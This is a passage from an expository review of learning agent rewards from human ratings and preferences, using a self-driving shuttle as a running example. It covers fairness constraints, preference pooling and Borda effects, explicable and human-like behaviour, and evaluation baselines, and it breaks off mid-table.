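| Equal results | 5 | 15 | 60 |

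Under equal shares, everyone gets the same amount. Under equity, people get shares in proportion to what they contribute. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020) takes this equity model from the psychologist J. Stacy Adams. Under a guaranteed minimum, everyone gets at least a set amount, here two parts, and the robot uses the rest as productively as it can.

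Equity depends on what counts as a contribution. Ana contributes three times as many points per part as Ben, but if they work the same hours, equity by hours gives them ten parts each. *FAIRO* (Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, 2023) uses "equity" differently, to mean fairness in the effects of decisions, which is closer to the last row of the table, where both workers earn 30 points.

A formal measure may also differ from what people consider fair. Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, started with a measure based on skills and preferences. Its skill component is best when each person's tasks, weighted by skill, add up to the same total, so it would give Ana 5 parts and Ben 15. Earlier work had found that a measure based on skill matched the judgements of outside observers, such as a supervisor. But when six people decorated virtual cookies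 under a robot's direction, the results suggested that the measure may not match what team members consider fair. Chang and colleagues then designed a measure based on equity. Seven new participants tended to prefer a robot that used this measure over one that only maximised output. Both studies are tiny, and the output-maximising robot came first, so practice may have influenced the answers.

### A floor for the weaker player

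Claure, Chen and colleagues built the guaranteed minimum into a learning algorithm. They treat the robot's task as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Here, the options are teammates, and the payoff is how well the chosen person performs. A common solution is to choose the person with the highest value of

average score so far + 2√(ln T / n)

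where T is the total number of turns in the task and n is the number of turns that person has had. The second term is large for someone who has had few turns, so the algorithm tries everyone. Once it has enough evidence, it hardly ever picks the weaker teammates.

To prevent this, the algorithm divides the task into short blocks and reserves one turn in each block for each person. With two people and a floor of 25 per cent, a block has four turns. Each person gets one, and the other two go to whoever has the higher value. A floor of 33 per cent leaves one free turn in every three, and a floor of 50 per cent leaves none, so the two people get equal shares. The researchers prove that the algorithm does almost as well as one that respects the same floor but always gives the free turns to the best player. Because both algorithms respect the floor, the proof doesn't cover how much the floor itself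 reduces the total. In the example with Ana and Ben, it reduces the total by 8 points out of 120.

The researchers recruited 290 people online and analysed data from 282. Pairs of participants played a shared game of Tetris with 30 turns of seven pieces each, and the algorithm decided who controlled each turn. The weaker players trusted the system more with a floor of 33 per cent than with one of 25 per cent. (The paper gives p = 0.025 for the overall effect on trust, but its test statistic corresponds to 0.045.) They didn't trust it significantly more with a floor of 50 per cent than with either of the lower floors. Raising the floor didn't significantly lower team scores.

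Perceived fairness did not differ significantly between the three floors. Some participants thought the stronger player deserved more turns. One wrote that favouring the better player "makes sense but was why it felt unfair". With the 25 per cent floor, however, the weaker players rated the system's fairness to themselves at 3.97 out of 7 on average, while the stronger players gave it 4.82. A robot that tried to learn the right floor from fairness ratings would therefore get a weak signal, and the floor it learned would depend partly on which players gave the ratings.

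### Judgements that shift during a game

In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) studied how these judgements change over time. Forty people each played a Space Invaders game against a robot called Shutter, while a second robot, Nao, helped the players. In the first two-minute game, Nao divided its help equally. In each of the next two, it helped only one player during either the first or the last minute, and divided its help equally for the rest of the game. Half of the participants received the extra help, and the other half saw Shutter receive it. After each game, participants watched a recording and rated, from 1 to 5, how fair Nao's support had been up to each of three points and then over the whole game.

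| Unequal help | After 5 seconds | After 60 seconds | After 119 seconds | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| Last minute | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

After an unfair first minute, a full minute of equal help raised the rating only from 1.92 to 2.22, which was not a significant recovery. In the other game, a minute of equal help at the start was rated 3.28. People can therefore rate the same behaviour very differently depending on what came before it. This is partly because the question asked them to consider everything up to that point. But passengers who rate a whole journey do the same, and a reward function that depends only on the current second can't explain their ratings.

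The whole-game ratings were also lower than the average of the three earlier ones. One unfair minute seems to have lowered the rating of the whole game, no matter when it happened. This is a problem for methods that treat a rating as the sum of rewards at each step, as is the passenger who judges a ride by its worst moment.

People who benefited from the extra help rated Nao's fairness over whole games only slightly higher than those who lost out (2.45 compared with 1.96), and this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Their explanations differed more, with references to bias making up 23 per cent of explanations when Shutter benefited and 11 per cent when the participant did.

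The researchers also tested a theory from organisational psychology that people consider an act unfair when it leaves them worse off, the actor could have behaved differently, and the act breaks a moral standard. They checked how well simple yes-or-no rules predicted ratings of "unfair", using only ratings from participants who saw Shutter benefit. They scored each rule with F1, which is 1 when the rule flags every moment rated unfair and no others.

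| Rule predicts "unfair" when the participant reports | F1 |
|---|---|
| Being worse off | 0.89 |
| A moral violation | 0.88 |
| That Nao had alternatives | 0.76 |
| Being worse off and a moral violation | 0.89 |
| All three | 0.78 |

Most participants thought Nao had alternatives throughout, so that condition did little to separate fair moments from unfair ones. The researchers measured moral violations by asking how socially appropriate Nao's decisions were, which is close to asking about fairness again, so that result is less informative than it looks. The condition of being worse off is more useful to an engineer, since a shuttle can estimate how many seconds it delays another driver. But in the game with equal help, the same rule scored only 0.60, so people's sense of having lost out doesn't fully account for their judgements.

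### Keeping a record of who was satisfied

A learner can take history into account by making it part of the state. FAIRO, the system from Zhao and colleagues, keeps two numbers for each person, one for unsatisfied moments and one for satisfied ones. Suppose three people share a room and want it at 18, 20 and 24 degrees, and each will accept anything within 2 degrees. Setting the room to the average, 20.7, would always satisfy the second person and never the other two, and this difference would soon appear in their records.

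At each step, FAIRO adds 0.01 to either the satisfied or the unsatisfied number in each person's record, then rescales the pair so that their squares sum to 1. It compares records by cosine similarity, which is 0.96 for records of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and 0 for someone who is always satisfied and someone who never is. FAIRO finds the person whose record differs most from the others and learns whether to raise, lower or keep that person's weight. The temperature is a weighted sum of everyone's preferred temperatures, so the weights apply to people rather than features.

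Zhao and colleagues tested FAIRO in a simulated house with three occupants who preferred temperatures between 62 and 77 degrees Fahrenheit, depending on what they were doing. After training, all three were about equally satisfied, with an average score of roughly 0.64. Satisfaction was much less equal when the system averaged their preferences or let them take turns. But taking turns gave higher average satisfaction, so FAIRO achieved equality partly by leaving some occupants less satisfied.

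A related weakness of the similarity measure is that it counts the house as perfectly fair if nobody is ever satisfied, because all the records are then identical. FAIRO avoids this outcome by also rewarding thermal comfort. The occupants were programs, and the system compared temperatures to decide whether they were satisfied. A shuttle could fill the same kind of record with ratings from its passengers, but it would have no entries for drivers who never rate it.

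### Inferring fairness from offers

Behaviour can also indicate how much someone values fairness. In the ultimatum game, a proposer demands part of a sum of money and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. People sometimes reject offers as high as 40 per cent, which someone who cared only about money would never do.

Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tried to recover the priorities of simulated proposers from their demands. Each proposer had two hidden numbers. One set how much it valued wealth over fairness, and the other, w, set how much it followed its own values instead of social custom:

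demand = w × (demand based on values) + (1 − w) × (demand based on custom)

The proposer estimated the custom as the midpoint between the lowest demand responders had rejected and the highest they had accepted.

Suppose the customary demand is 500 out of 1,000 and the proposer demands 600. Based on its values alone, it might demand 700, with w = 0.5, or 900, with w = 0.25. A fairly moderate proposer and a greedy one who mostly follows custom therefore make the same demand. If the customary demand rises to 600, the first will demand 650 and the second 675, which tells them apart. If it stays at 500, more observations won't distinguish them.

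The observer knew the exact formula and tried every combination of the two numbers on a fine grid. With a few rounds of data, an average of about 69 combinations fitted equally well. Even with up to 20 rounds, only about 60 per cent of cases had a single best answer. The observer then played further rounds as the responder, choosing replies that would shift the proposer's idea of the custom. This raised the share of unique answers from 57 per cent after ten rounds of data to 87 per cent, with an average of 8.2 extra rounds. When the observer instead asked what the proposer would have demanded if an earlier reply had been different, the share rose to 84 per cent with an average of 1.8 questions.

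These proposers followed the observer's model exactly and never changed their values, so real people's values would be harder to infer. Real people might also find the hypothetical questions difficult, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. The same ambiguity could affect ratings. A passenger may rate waiting "good" because they care about the other drivers or because waiting is the local custom. These two motives would lead to different ratings in a city where everyone pushes in.

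### Three passengers and three merges

So far, the learner has been trying to recover the priorities of the person who gave each rating. Many systems instead fit one reward function to ratings pooled from different people. Suppose three passengers rate the shuttle's merges from 0 (terrible) to 4 (excellent). The first two are in a hurry, and the third cares most about the other drivers.

| | A: pushes in | B: waits smoothly | C: brakes hard |
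|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Passenger 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Passenger 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Average rating | 2.67 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A model that learns the average rating ranks B highest, a compromise that is nobody's first choice. If the model learns from pairwise preferences instead, it ranks A highest, even though Passenger 3 considers A terrible and Passengers 1 and 2 only slightly prefer it to B. This happens because a comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen option is.

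The last row of the table is the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the standard method of learning from pooled preferences ranks options by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any value.

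The choice of clips can change the winner because the Borda count depends on which options are in the set. Suppose the operator adds two clumsy merges, which Passengers 1 and 2 rank between B and C, and Passenger 3 ranks between B and A. B now wins three quarters of its comparisons and overtakes A, which still wins two thirds, although no passenger has changed their mind about A or B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical scores by least squares recovers the average score, so the Borda result doesn't carry over directly to ratings. The rating methods described earlier do much the same. R4 favours a ranking by average rating. In RbRL, the squared return cancels out of the class probabilities, so if the boundaries are fixed, the best-fitting return depends only on the average midpoint of the classes people chose. With evenly spaced boundaries, this also ranks behaviours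 by average rating.

However, the average depends on how people use the scale. If each passenger spread their ratings of the three merges evenly across it, B would get a 2 from everyone and A would have the highest average, 2.67. Siththaranjan and colleagues' analysis explains this result. Because an option's Borda count equals its average percentile in each person's own ranking, averaging ratings that record only percentiles restores the Borda order.

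Ratings can give weight to a minority's strong feelings, but raters can also gain by exaggerating. If Passenger 1 rated B at 0 instead of 3, B's average would fall to 2 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also answer strategically under the Borda count.

### What survives pooling

Pooling preferences does less harm when people agree. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) prove that if everyone's dislike of unsafe behaviour outweighs all their other preferences, a reward function learned from unlimited pooled preferences ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. A shuttle operator could therefore pool judgements about collisions with some confidence, even if passengers disagree about pushing in.

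Lin and Brown also prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the pooled reward function ranks trajectories exactly as that group does. The threshold depends on how many trajectories lie between two disputed ones in the group's ranking. Any disagreement about a ranking involves at least one pair of neighbours, so for n trajectories the threshold is always 1 − 1/n, which is 67 per cent for three merges and 99 per cent for a hundred. The theorem therefore guarantees an exact match only in extreme cases. But in their experiments, even a majority that supplied ten times as much data as the others pulled the learned rewards towards its own goals. On a shuttle, a few commuters who rate every trip could have the same effect without being a majority of passengers.

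An operator may not notice a minority, because its ratings look like mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that predicts a range of values for each option instead of a single number. A wide range can reveal disagreement even if nobody recorded who gave which answer, but it can also come from careless answers or one person's changing standards. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) examines whether preferences alone are enough to distinguish a minority from noise and to group people by objective. In principle they can be, if the data show who gave each answer, because a minority disagrees with the majority consistently.

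### Individual models, shared features and a few policies

The most direct response to disagreement is to train a separate reward function for each person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the appeal with a population split 51 to 49 per cent between two options. A system that can't tell people apart must either disappoint 49 per cent of them every time or disappoint everyone about half the time. But a separate reward function needs many ratings from each person, and most passengers will give only a few.

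Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use a reward function that is a weighted sum, like the shuttle's, except that a neural network learns the features from many people's preferences. Everyone shares these features, but each person has their own weights. For a new person, the system fits only the weights, which is a much simpler problem. Nobody has to say what the features mean, and a policy that takes weights as an input can use the new ones immediately.

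The researchers tested this on language model responses with simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of the text, such as its length. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the system predicted that rater's choices correctly about 70 per cent of the time, and after about 30 it had adapted well. Fitting new weights to features from a model trained on pooled answers did no better than using that model unchanged. The features have to come from data that identify the raters, because training on pooled answers can discard the properties people disagree about.

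Their mathematical analysis also shows why the number of raters matters. With a fixed number of people, their bound on the prediction error stays above zero however many answers each person gives, whereas adding people brings it down to zero. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when each answer comes from a new person. An operator who wants good shared features should therefore ask many passengers a few questions each, which is the opposite of what individual models need.

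*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which divides users into a small number of groups and trains one policy for each. Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that an operator can't properly test a different policy for every user, especially for regulated devices such as medical exoskeletons. PREC learns from two-class ratings, with single segments labelled "good" or "bad".

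PREC first trains a shared network, without labels, to predict how the robot's state will change. It then starts with several reward functions and assigns each user to the one that best explains their labels. It refits each reward function mainly to its own group's labels, but gives a small weight to everyone else's so that the reward function for a small group doesn't overfit. It repeats the assignment and refitting, then trains a policy for each group.

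In tests with four simulated walking robots, 30 scripted users gave 50 or 100 labels each. Kim and colleagues scored how well the resulting policies matched each user's priorities. They compared the average score, the average among the worst-off 30 per cent, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. With accurate labels, policies for three or five groups of users did better on all three measures than a single pooled policy or a separate policy for each user. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16 or 28 per cent of the labels.

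PREC probably beat individual models because labels were scarce, so the result could change with regular passengers who give hundreds of ratings. The scripted users also had the same threshold for "good". PREC has no separate setting for strictness, so with real people it might put strict and lenient raters in different groups even if they wanted the same behaviour. Shared features have an advantage here because a designer could give each rater their own class boundaries as well as their own weights.

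All three approaches suit comfort better than fairness. If one passenger likes gentle braking and another doesn't mind hard stops, the shuttle can usually please each in turn. But if it learns that Passengers 1 and 2 like pushing in, it will push in whenever they ride, and the drivers in the queue will wait longer. A more accurate model of the passenger makes this worse. The operator could also collect ratings from other road users, or guarantee them a minimum, such as letting in at least one car at every merge, and personalise only what the shuttle does beyond that.

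## Predictable and human-like behaviour

The drivers in the queue also have to guess what the shuttle will do next. It is tempting to think that an agent trained on people's ratings will become easier to anticipate and more like a person. Testing that idea means separating four properties that are easy to confuse:

- Behaviour is predictable if an observer who knows the agent's goal can foresee what it will do.
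- It is legible if it reveals the goal to an observer who doesn't know it.
- It is explicable if it matches what the observer expects of this particular agent.
- It is human-like if it resembles what a person would do in the same situation.

Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, found that researchers used the terms predictability, legibility and explicability in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways, and separated the three. All three depend on an observer's beliefs, whereas human-likeness depends on how people behave. An agent can have any one of these four properties and lack another.

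| Case | Property it has | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle drives straight towards a junction that leads to both the station and the hospital | Predictable | Legible |
| The shuttle takes either of two equally good routes round a park | Explicable | Predictable |
| The shuttle moves into the exit lane two kilometres early | Legible | Explicable |
| An impatient driver brakes and swerves on impulse | Human-like | Predictable |
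| A driver turns off without signalling | Human-like | Legible |
| The shuttle rolls through a stop sign, as many drivers do, but its passengers expect a machine to stop | Human-like | Explicable |

Making an agent more legible can make it less explicable. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, model an observer who uses Bayes' rule to work out what the agent is doing, and who allows for the possibility that it has malfunctioned or has some unknown purpose. Suppose a driver behind the shuttle thinks it is equally likely to be going to the station, on the left, or the hospital, straight on. The driver assigns these probabilities to two manoeuvres:

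| Manoeuvre | If going to the station | If going to the hospital | If unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves left near the junction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Swerves left long before it | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

If the driver considers only the two destinations, the swerve is more legible, because it raises the probability that the destination is the station to 98 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the ordinary move. But if the driver starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that something else is going on, the swerve raises the probability of the station to only 68 per cent and increases the suspicion to 30 per cent. The ordinary move is then better on both counts, since it raises the probability of the station to 80 per cent and reduces the suspicion to 4 per cent.

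### Learning what an observer expects

An observer's expectations are usually hidden from the agent. Gong and Zhang developed a way to learn them in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022). In their example, a drone flies through a strong wind that the observer doesn't know about. The observer expects a nearly straight flight, which the wind may make impossible. A wide curve is the more efficient alternative, but a zigzag looks more like what the observer expects.

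Their method, explicable policy search (EPS), assumes that the observer has their own reward function and their own beliefs about how actions change the world, which may be false. Together these produce the behaviour the observer expects. EPS looks for the policy that maximises

expected return + λ × explicability

The return comes from a reward function that the designers wrote. Explicability is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's trajectories and those the observer expects, so it is at most zero. The weight λ determines how much return the agent will give up to meet the observer's expectations.

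Suppose the car ahead stops suddenly, and an observer expects the shuttle to brake with probability 0.7 and to change lanes with probability 0.3. A shuttle that always brakes has an explicability of −0.36. One that chooses at random in the expected proportions scores zero, the highest possible score, although it is harder to predict. If changing lanes brings one more unit of return than braking, the best policy changes lanes 41 per cent of the time when λ = 2 and 96 per cent when λ = 0.25.

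The agent knows neither what the observer believes about the world nor which policy they expect. Gong and Zhang show that it doesn't need to learn these separately, because only their combination matters:

u = log(believed probability of the next state) + log(expected probability of the action)

This score says how expected each step is. To learn it, EPS shows people pairs of segments and asks which one they expected more. It assumes that the probability of choosing a segment is proportional to exp(the sum of u over the segment), which is the exponential choice model with expectedness in place of reward. A neural network learns u from the answers, and the agent then trains on

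designers' reward + λ × (u + randomness of the environment + randomness of the policy)

The two measures of randomness are entropies. Without them, the agent would always try to do the most expected thing instead of matching the full range of expectations. The environment term also draws the agent towards places where outcomes are more random, because its choices matter less there.

Gong and Zhang prove that only one u reproduces the observer's expectations exactly. Finding it could require fitting every possible pair of trajectories, so in practice they normalise the learned scores.

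### Pits, ice and a sleety road

The first tests used four simulated maps, with programs acting as observers who had false beliefs about the agent. On two maps, the observer thought the agent was likely to fall into any pit it went near. On the other two, the observer thought the agent would slip on ice and cope well with sand. The agent actually handled ice well, but it easily got stuck in sand on one map and only slowed down in it on the other.

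Gong and Zhang compared EPS with a policy trained only on the designers' reward, one trained only on the observer's expectations, and a combination that multiplied the action probabilities of two such policies. The table shows average returns over 100 runs.

| Map | EPS | Reward only | Expectations only | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, first layout | 95.5 | 97.5 | 74.5 | 93.9 |
| Pit, second layout | 94.1 | 95.7 | 23.3 | 95.6 |
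| Ice or treacherous sand | 96.8 | 94.5 | −50.8 | −178.8 |
| Ice or slow sand | 92.4 | 93.3 | 26.5 | 90.1 |

EPS took a detour around the pit, which was neither the shortest route nor the one the observer expected. It went against expectations and chose the ice when the sand was dangerous, but took the sand when it was only slower. The researchers tuned λ by hand, to between 2.0 and 2.8. Gong and Zhang report in their supplement that EPS behaved like the policy trained only on reward when the observers had no false beliefs.

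They also report that EPS had the highest explicability on every map. However, most of the printed scores for EPS and its rivals are far above zero, which is impossible under their definition. Each score equals the return or is slightly below it, so it probably includes the return. If so, subtracting the return leaves a penalty of 0.2 to 2.1 for EPS and 2.5 to 4.9 for the reward-only policy. EPS would then have met expectations better than the reward-only policy on every map, but the expectations-only policy would have met them better than EPS on the two maps with ice and sand.

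Gong and Zhang then ran an online study in which a car is on a slippery highway and the vehicle ahead suddenly slows down. Twelve of 14 participants expected the brakes to work well despite the sleet. These participants supplied the comparisons for learning u, and their views on what matters in driving determined the designers' reward. Eleven new participants rated the resulting behaviours from 1 to 10.

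| Policy | What the car did | Return | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPS | Braked, then changed lanes | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| Reward only | Changed lanes immediately | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| Expectations only | Braked and stayed in its lane | 9.6 | 5.9 |

The car that only braked came dangerously close to the one in front, so following people's expectations alone would have been unsafe. EPS produced a good compromise and scored 1.7 points higher than the braking car, although that difference is uncertain with only 11 raters. The ratings measured how much people liked each behaviour, which may differ from how much they expected it.

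EPS does not guarantee safety, since a large enough λ can make the agent follow a dangerous expectation. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) therefore lets the designer set a safety bound. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) extends the approach to agents that learn, to limit risk during and after training.

EPS also assumes that watching the agent doesn't change the observer's beliefs. A car that brakes first on sleet, because people expect it to, might strengthen their false belief that braking works. In some cases it would be better to tell passengers that the road is slippery.

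### Three ways to measure human-likeness

Researchers can measure how far an agent's behaviour is from recorded human behaviour, train a classifier to tell the two apart, or ask people for their opinion. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2019), in *Learning Accurate, Comfortable and Human-like Driving*, used a distance and a classifier to train a neural network on 50 hours of real driving. From camera images and maps, the network predicts the steering angle and speed that the human driver will choose over the next half-second. Its loss is

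prediction error + 0.1 × oscillation − log D

The oscillation term penalises abrupt changes in the predicted steering and speed, as a rough measure of physical comfort. D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a human produced the predicted manoeuvre. If D is 50 per cent, the last term adds 0.69 to the loss, and if D is 10 per cent, it adds 2.30. The classifier trains alongside the network, so the network has to produce increasingly convincing imitations.

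Hecker and colleagues sorted short human manoeuvres into 75 clusters and counted a prediction as human-like if it fell into the same cluster as what the driver did at that moment. The table shows the results on about ten hours of driving that they had kept out of training.

| Trained for | Steering error | Speed error | Sideways oscillation | Forward oscillation | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
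| Accuracy | 8.41° | 4.81 km/h | 1.69 | 0.78 | 27.7% |
| Accuracy and comfort | 8.81° | 5.24 km/h | 1.66 | 0.41 | 27.8% |
| All three | 7.96° | 4.79 km/h | 1.46 | 0.34 | 29.3% |

Adding comfort nearly halved the forward oscillation but made the predictions less accurate. Adding the classifier as well made them more accurate than they had been before either addition, and gave the best overall result on every measure. But the gain in human-likeness was small and very uneven. On winding mountain roads, the classifier raised the human-likeness score from 28 to 47 per cent, but near intersections the score stayed at about 35 per cent, below the 37 per cent of the network trained only for accuracy.

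The cluster score is a coarse measure of accuracy. If the recorded driver stayed behind a lorry and the network predicted overtaking, the prediction counts as not human-like, even though many people would have overtaken. Adding map data, which has nothing to do with human style, raised the score from 20 to 28 per cent.

The classifier has the opposite weakness because its inputs are only steering angles and speeds, without the road. It can recognise movements that people make, but can't tell whether a person would make them on that particular road. It would classify a smooth left turn as human even where the road bends right. The network also never controlled a car, and nobody rated its driving.

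Asking people avoids both problems, but it measures what people believe human driving is like. They can be wrong even about their own.

### Passengers who misjudge their own driving

The argument that ratings make an agent more predictable and human-like requires that people give high ratings to behaviour they expect, that the learned reward function captures this preference, and that training a policy on that function preserves it. For the agent to become more human-like, people must also expect it to behave as a person would.

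The best evidence on which driving styles passengers prefer comes from *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018). Fifteen students drove in a simulator and later returned as passengers. They experienced an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's style and their own, without knowing that their own was included. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings to make the drives harder to recognise.

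On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their own style. The preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with the style participants perceived as their own, but the perceived style had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. One participant, commenting on their own driving, said it left "a lot of room", more than they would have left.

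Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. This supports the premise that people reward what is familiar. But participants rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so liking a style may also have led them to judge it similar to their own.

Another simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), found a similar pattern. Most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. They misclassified their own style and gave it mediocre ratings.

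A shuttle trained on such ratings would probably drive more cautiously than its passengers do. Its driving would move further from recorded human driving, so it would score as less human-like on a measure of that distance, even though the passengers might say that it drives just as they would.

Gong and Zhang's highway study provides only weak evidence that people rate expected behaviour more highly. The car that braked, as most people expected, scored 0.9 points more than the one that changed lanes immediately, but this difference could easily be due to chance. People gave the highest rating to a car that did something in between.

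### What single ratings leave out

Even a passenger who values predictability can't easily express that preference by rating one clip at a time. Suppose the shuttle can join the queue behind either a red car or a blue car, and the passenger rates both merges "good". A shuttle that chooses between them at random gets "good" ratings every time. Its expected return is the average of the two returns, so the learned reward function gives it no incentive to be consistent. A designer would have to add something that records past behaviour, such as a feature for how closely a merge resembles earlier ones.

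A model of expectations may also be wrong for a particular person or situation. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that expectations learned from a crowd are much use for an individual, because people can expect very different things of the same task. In Basu and colleagues' study, the gap between people's preferred driving style and their own varied significantly between driving tasks.

Training can make an agent more predictable, since a policy that maximises a fixed reward function often behaves the same way in identical situations. It is harder to predict what the agent will do in new situations. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) showed people examples of driving by a simulated car that always followed the same reward function, then asked them to pick its trajectory from four options in new traffic situations.

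People predicted the car's behaviour better when they had seen the full range of its strategies. The number of examples made no difference (its correlation with performance was 0.03). People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it would always merge in front. They were worse at predicting when it would merge behind than people who had seen neither. The best results came from examples that covered every strategy and that the researchers had chosen to be informative to an imperfect human learner.

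Raters' experience with an agent complicates any test of whether their ratings make it more predictable. Raters who watch many clips of a shuttle may get better at predicting its behaviour even if its policy is just as puzzling to a new passenger. They may also get worse if most of the clips come from older policies with different priorities.

People can infer something about an agent's priorities from its behaviour. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household agent different priorities among seven values, including achievement, pleasure and care for its surroundings. Participants saw 16 of its trajectories and tried to rank the values by their importance to the agent. The 48 rankings, three per trajectory, were clearly more accurate than random ones.

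This is evidence of legibility, since the participants were inferring the agent's goals. It doesn't show that they could have predicted its next action. For example, two shuttles might both rank fairness first, comfort second and progress last. One with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 waits smoothly, but one with weights of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 brakes hard to let others pass. The household agent's condition also affected its actions. When it valued achievement but started out exhausted, it slept first, which could mislead someone who saw only the beginning.

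The study also provides little evidence about learning from ratings, because the agent received its priorities directly and used a language model to plan for them. It shows that behaviour can reveal priorities when an agent pursues them deliberately. An agent that has learned slightly wrong weights might reveal them just as clearly, and passengers would then correctly infer priorities they never wanted it to have.

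Human-likeness might make an agent easier to predict. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) cites a finding that people predict human performance better than that of artificial agents. But some of the human drivers a self-driving shuttle might imitate are erratic, and passengers seem to prefer a calmer driving style than their own. An operator who wants a predictable shuttle should therefore test for predictability directly, by pausing a video just before each merge and asking people who have never rated the shuttle what it will do next.

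## Comparing the learned policy with baselines

If new passengers correctly guess the shuttle's next move 80 per cent of the time, we can conclude little from that figure until we know how often they correctly guess an untrained shuttle's next move. The untrained shuttle is a baseline, and we use other baselines to test other claims.

| Baseline | What it tests | Claim that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
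| Random policy | Whether the task is too easy | The agent learned something |
| Policy before feedback | Whether the ratings helped | Feedback improved the policy |
| Equal or hand-tuned weights | Whether a designer could have managed without raters | Asking people was worth the effort |
| Imitation of human data | Whether recordings of people would have been enough | Ratings add something that recordings lack |
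| Preference-based learning | Whether another kind of question works as well | Ratings are the better kind of feedback |
| Training on the true reward | How well the agent does with a correct reward function | The remaining errors come from the learned reward |

The policy before feedback can be a misleading baseline if the shuttle keeps practising while the ratings are collected, because practice alone may improve it. A fairer baseline is a policy that gets the same practice without the new ratings. Another baseline, equal weights, needs no ratings and can be hard to beat. In the household-robot experiment by Hwang and colleagues, equal weights would have been closer to the experts' weights than the estimates from 50 pairwise comparisons were.

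Researchers also need to check that the reward function matters. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. They replaced every reward with the same number, so the rewards gave the agent no information about what is good.

| Task | True reward | Constant reward | Random policy |
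|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 1,152 | 1,193 | 18 |
| Maze | 135 | 31 | 45 |
| Highway merge | 160 | 85 | 117 |

The constant reward beat the true one in 6 of 17 tasks, including the hopping task shown here. With a constant reward, the algorithm largely imitates the recordings, which works well if the recorded behaviour is good. A researcher who tested a learned reward function on this hopping task and compared the result only with a random policy would conclude that the function worked very well, even if it were meaningless. In the maze, the recorded agent wandered between random goals, so imitation failed and a good score is evidence of a good reward function. Each result is an average of only three runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

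The "true" reward is usually a formula written for the simulator, although researchers often treat training on it as the best possible result. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simulated robot whose reward formula counted only forward speed. Agents trained on preferences computed from the formula often moved aggressively and sometimes rolled over, while an agent trained on human preferences moved more naturally. Comfort and fairness have no true reward, so this baseline is available only in experiments that use a substitute reward.

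### A higher score and a worse ride

An evaluation has to test separately whether the learned reward function is right, whether the policy performs well under it, and whether people judge the behaviour to be better.

In the earlier example, weights of 0.5 for progress, 0.4 for comfort and 0.1 for fairness fitted the passenger's ratings of pushing in (A), smooth waiting (B) and hard braking (C). But those weights favoured D, which pushes in smoothly. Suppose the learner settles on them and the shuttle discovers D late in training. Twenty new raters, who care equally about the three features, then watch each version of the shuttle.

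| Version | Merge | Learned reward | New raters who say "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | A | 0.63 | 1 of 20 |
| After some training | B | 0.69 | 16 of 20 |
| After more training | D | 0.75 | 5 of 20 |

The learned reward rises throughout, even though the final shuttle is worse than the one before it. The training algorithm worked as intended, but the reward function gives fairness too little weight. Testing the reward function on held-out ratings wouldn't reveal the problem if those ratings also covered only merges like A, B and C.

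*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in simulated robots. The researchers trained reward functions on 52,326 simulated preferences per task, then trained a new policy on each function. The reference policy in the table learned from the true reward.

| Task | New preferences predicted correctly | Learned reward: new policy | Learned reward: reference | Success: new policy | Success: reference |
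|---|---|---|---|---|---|
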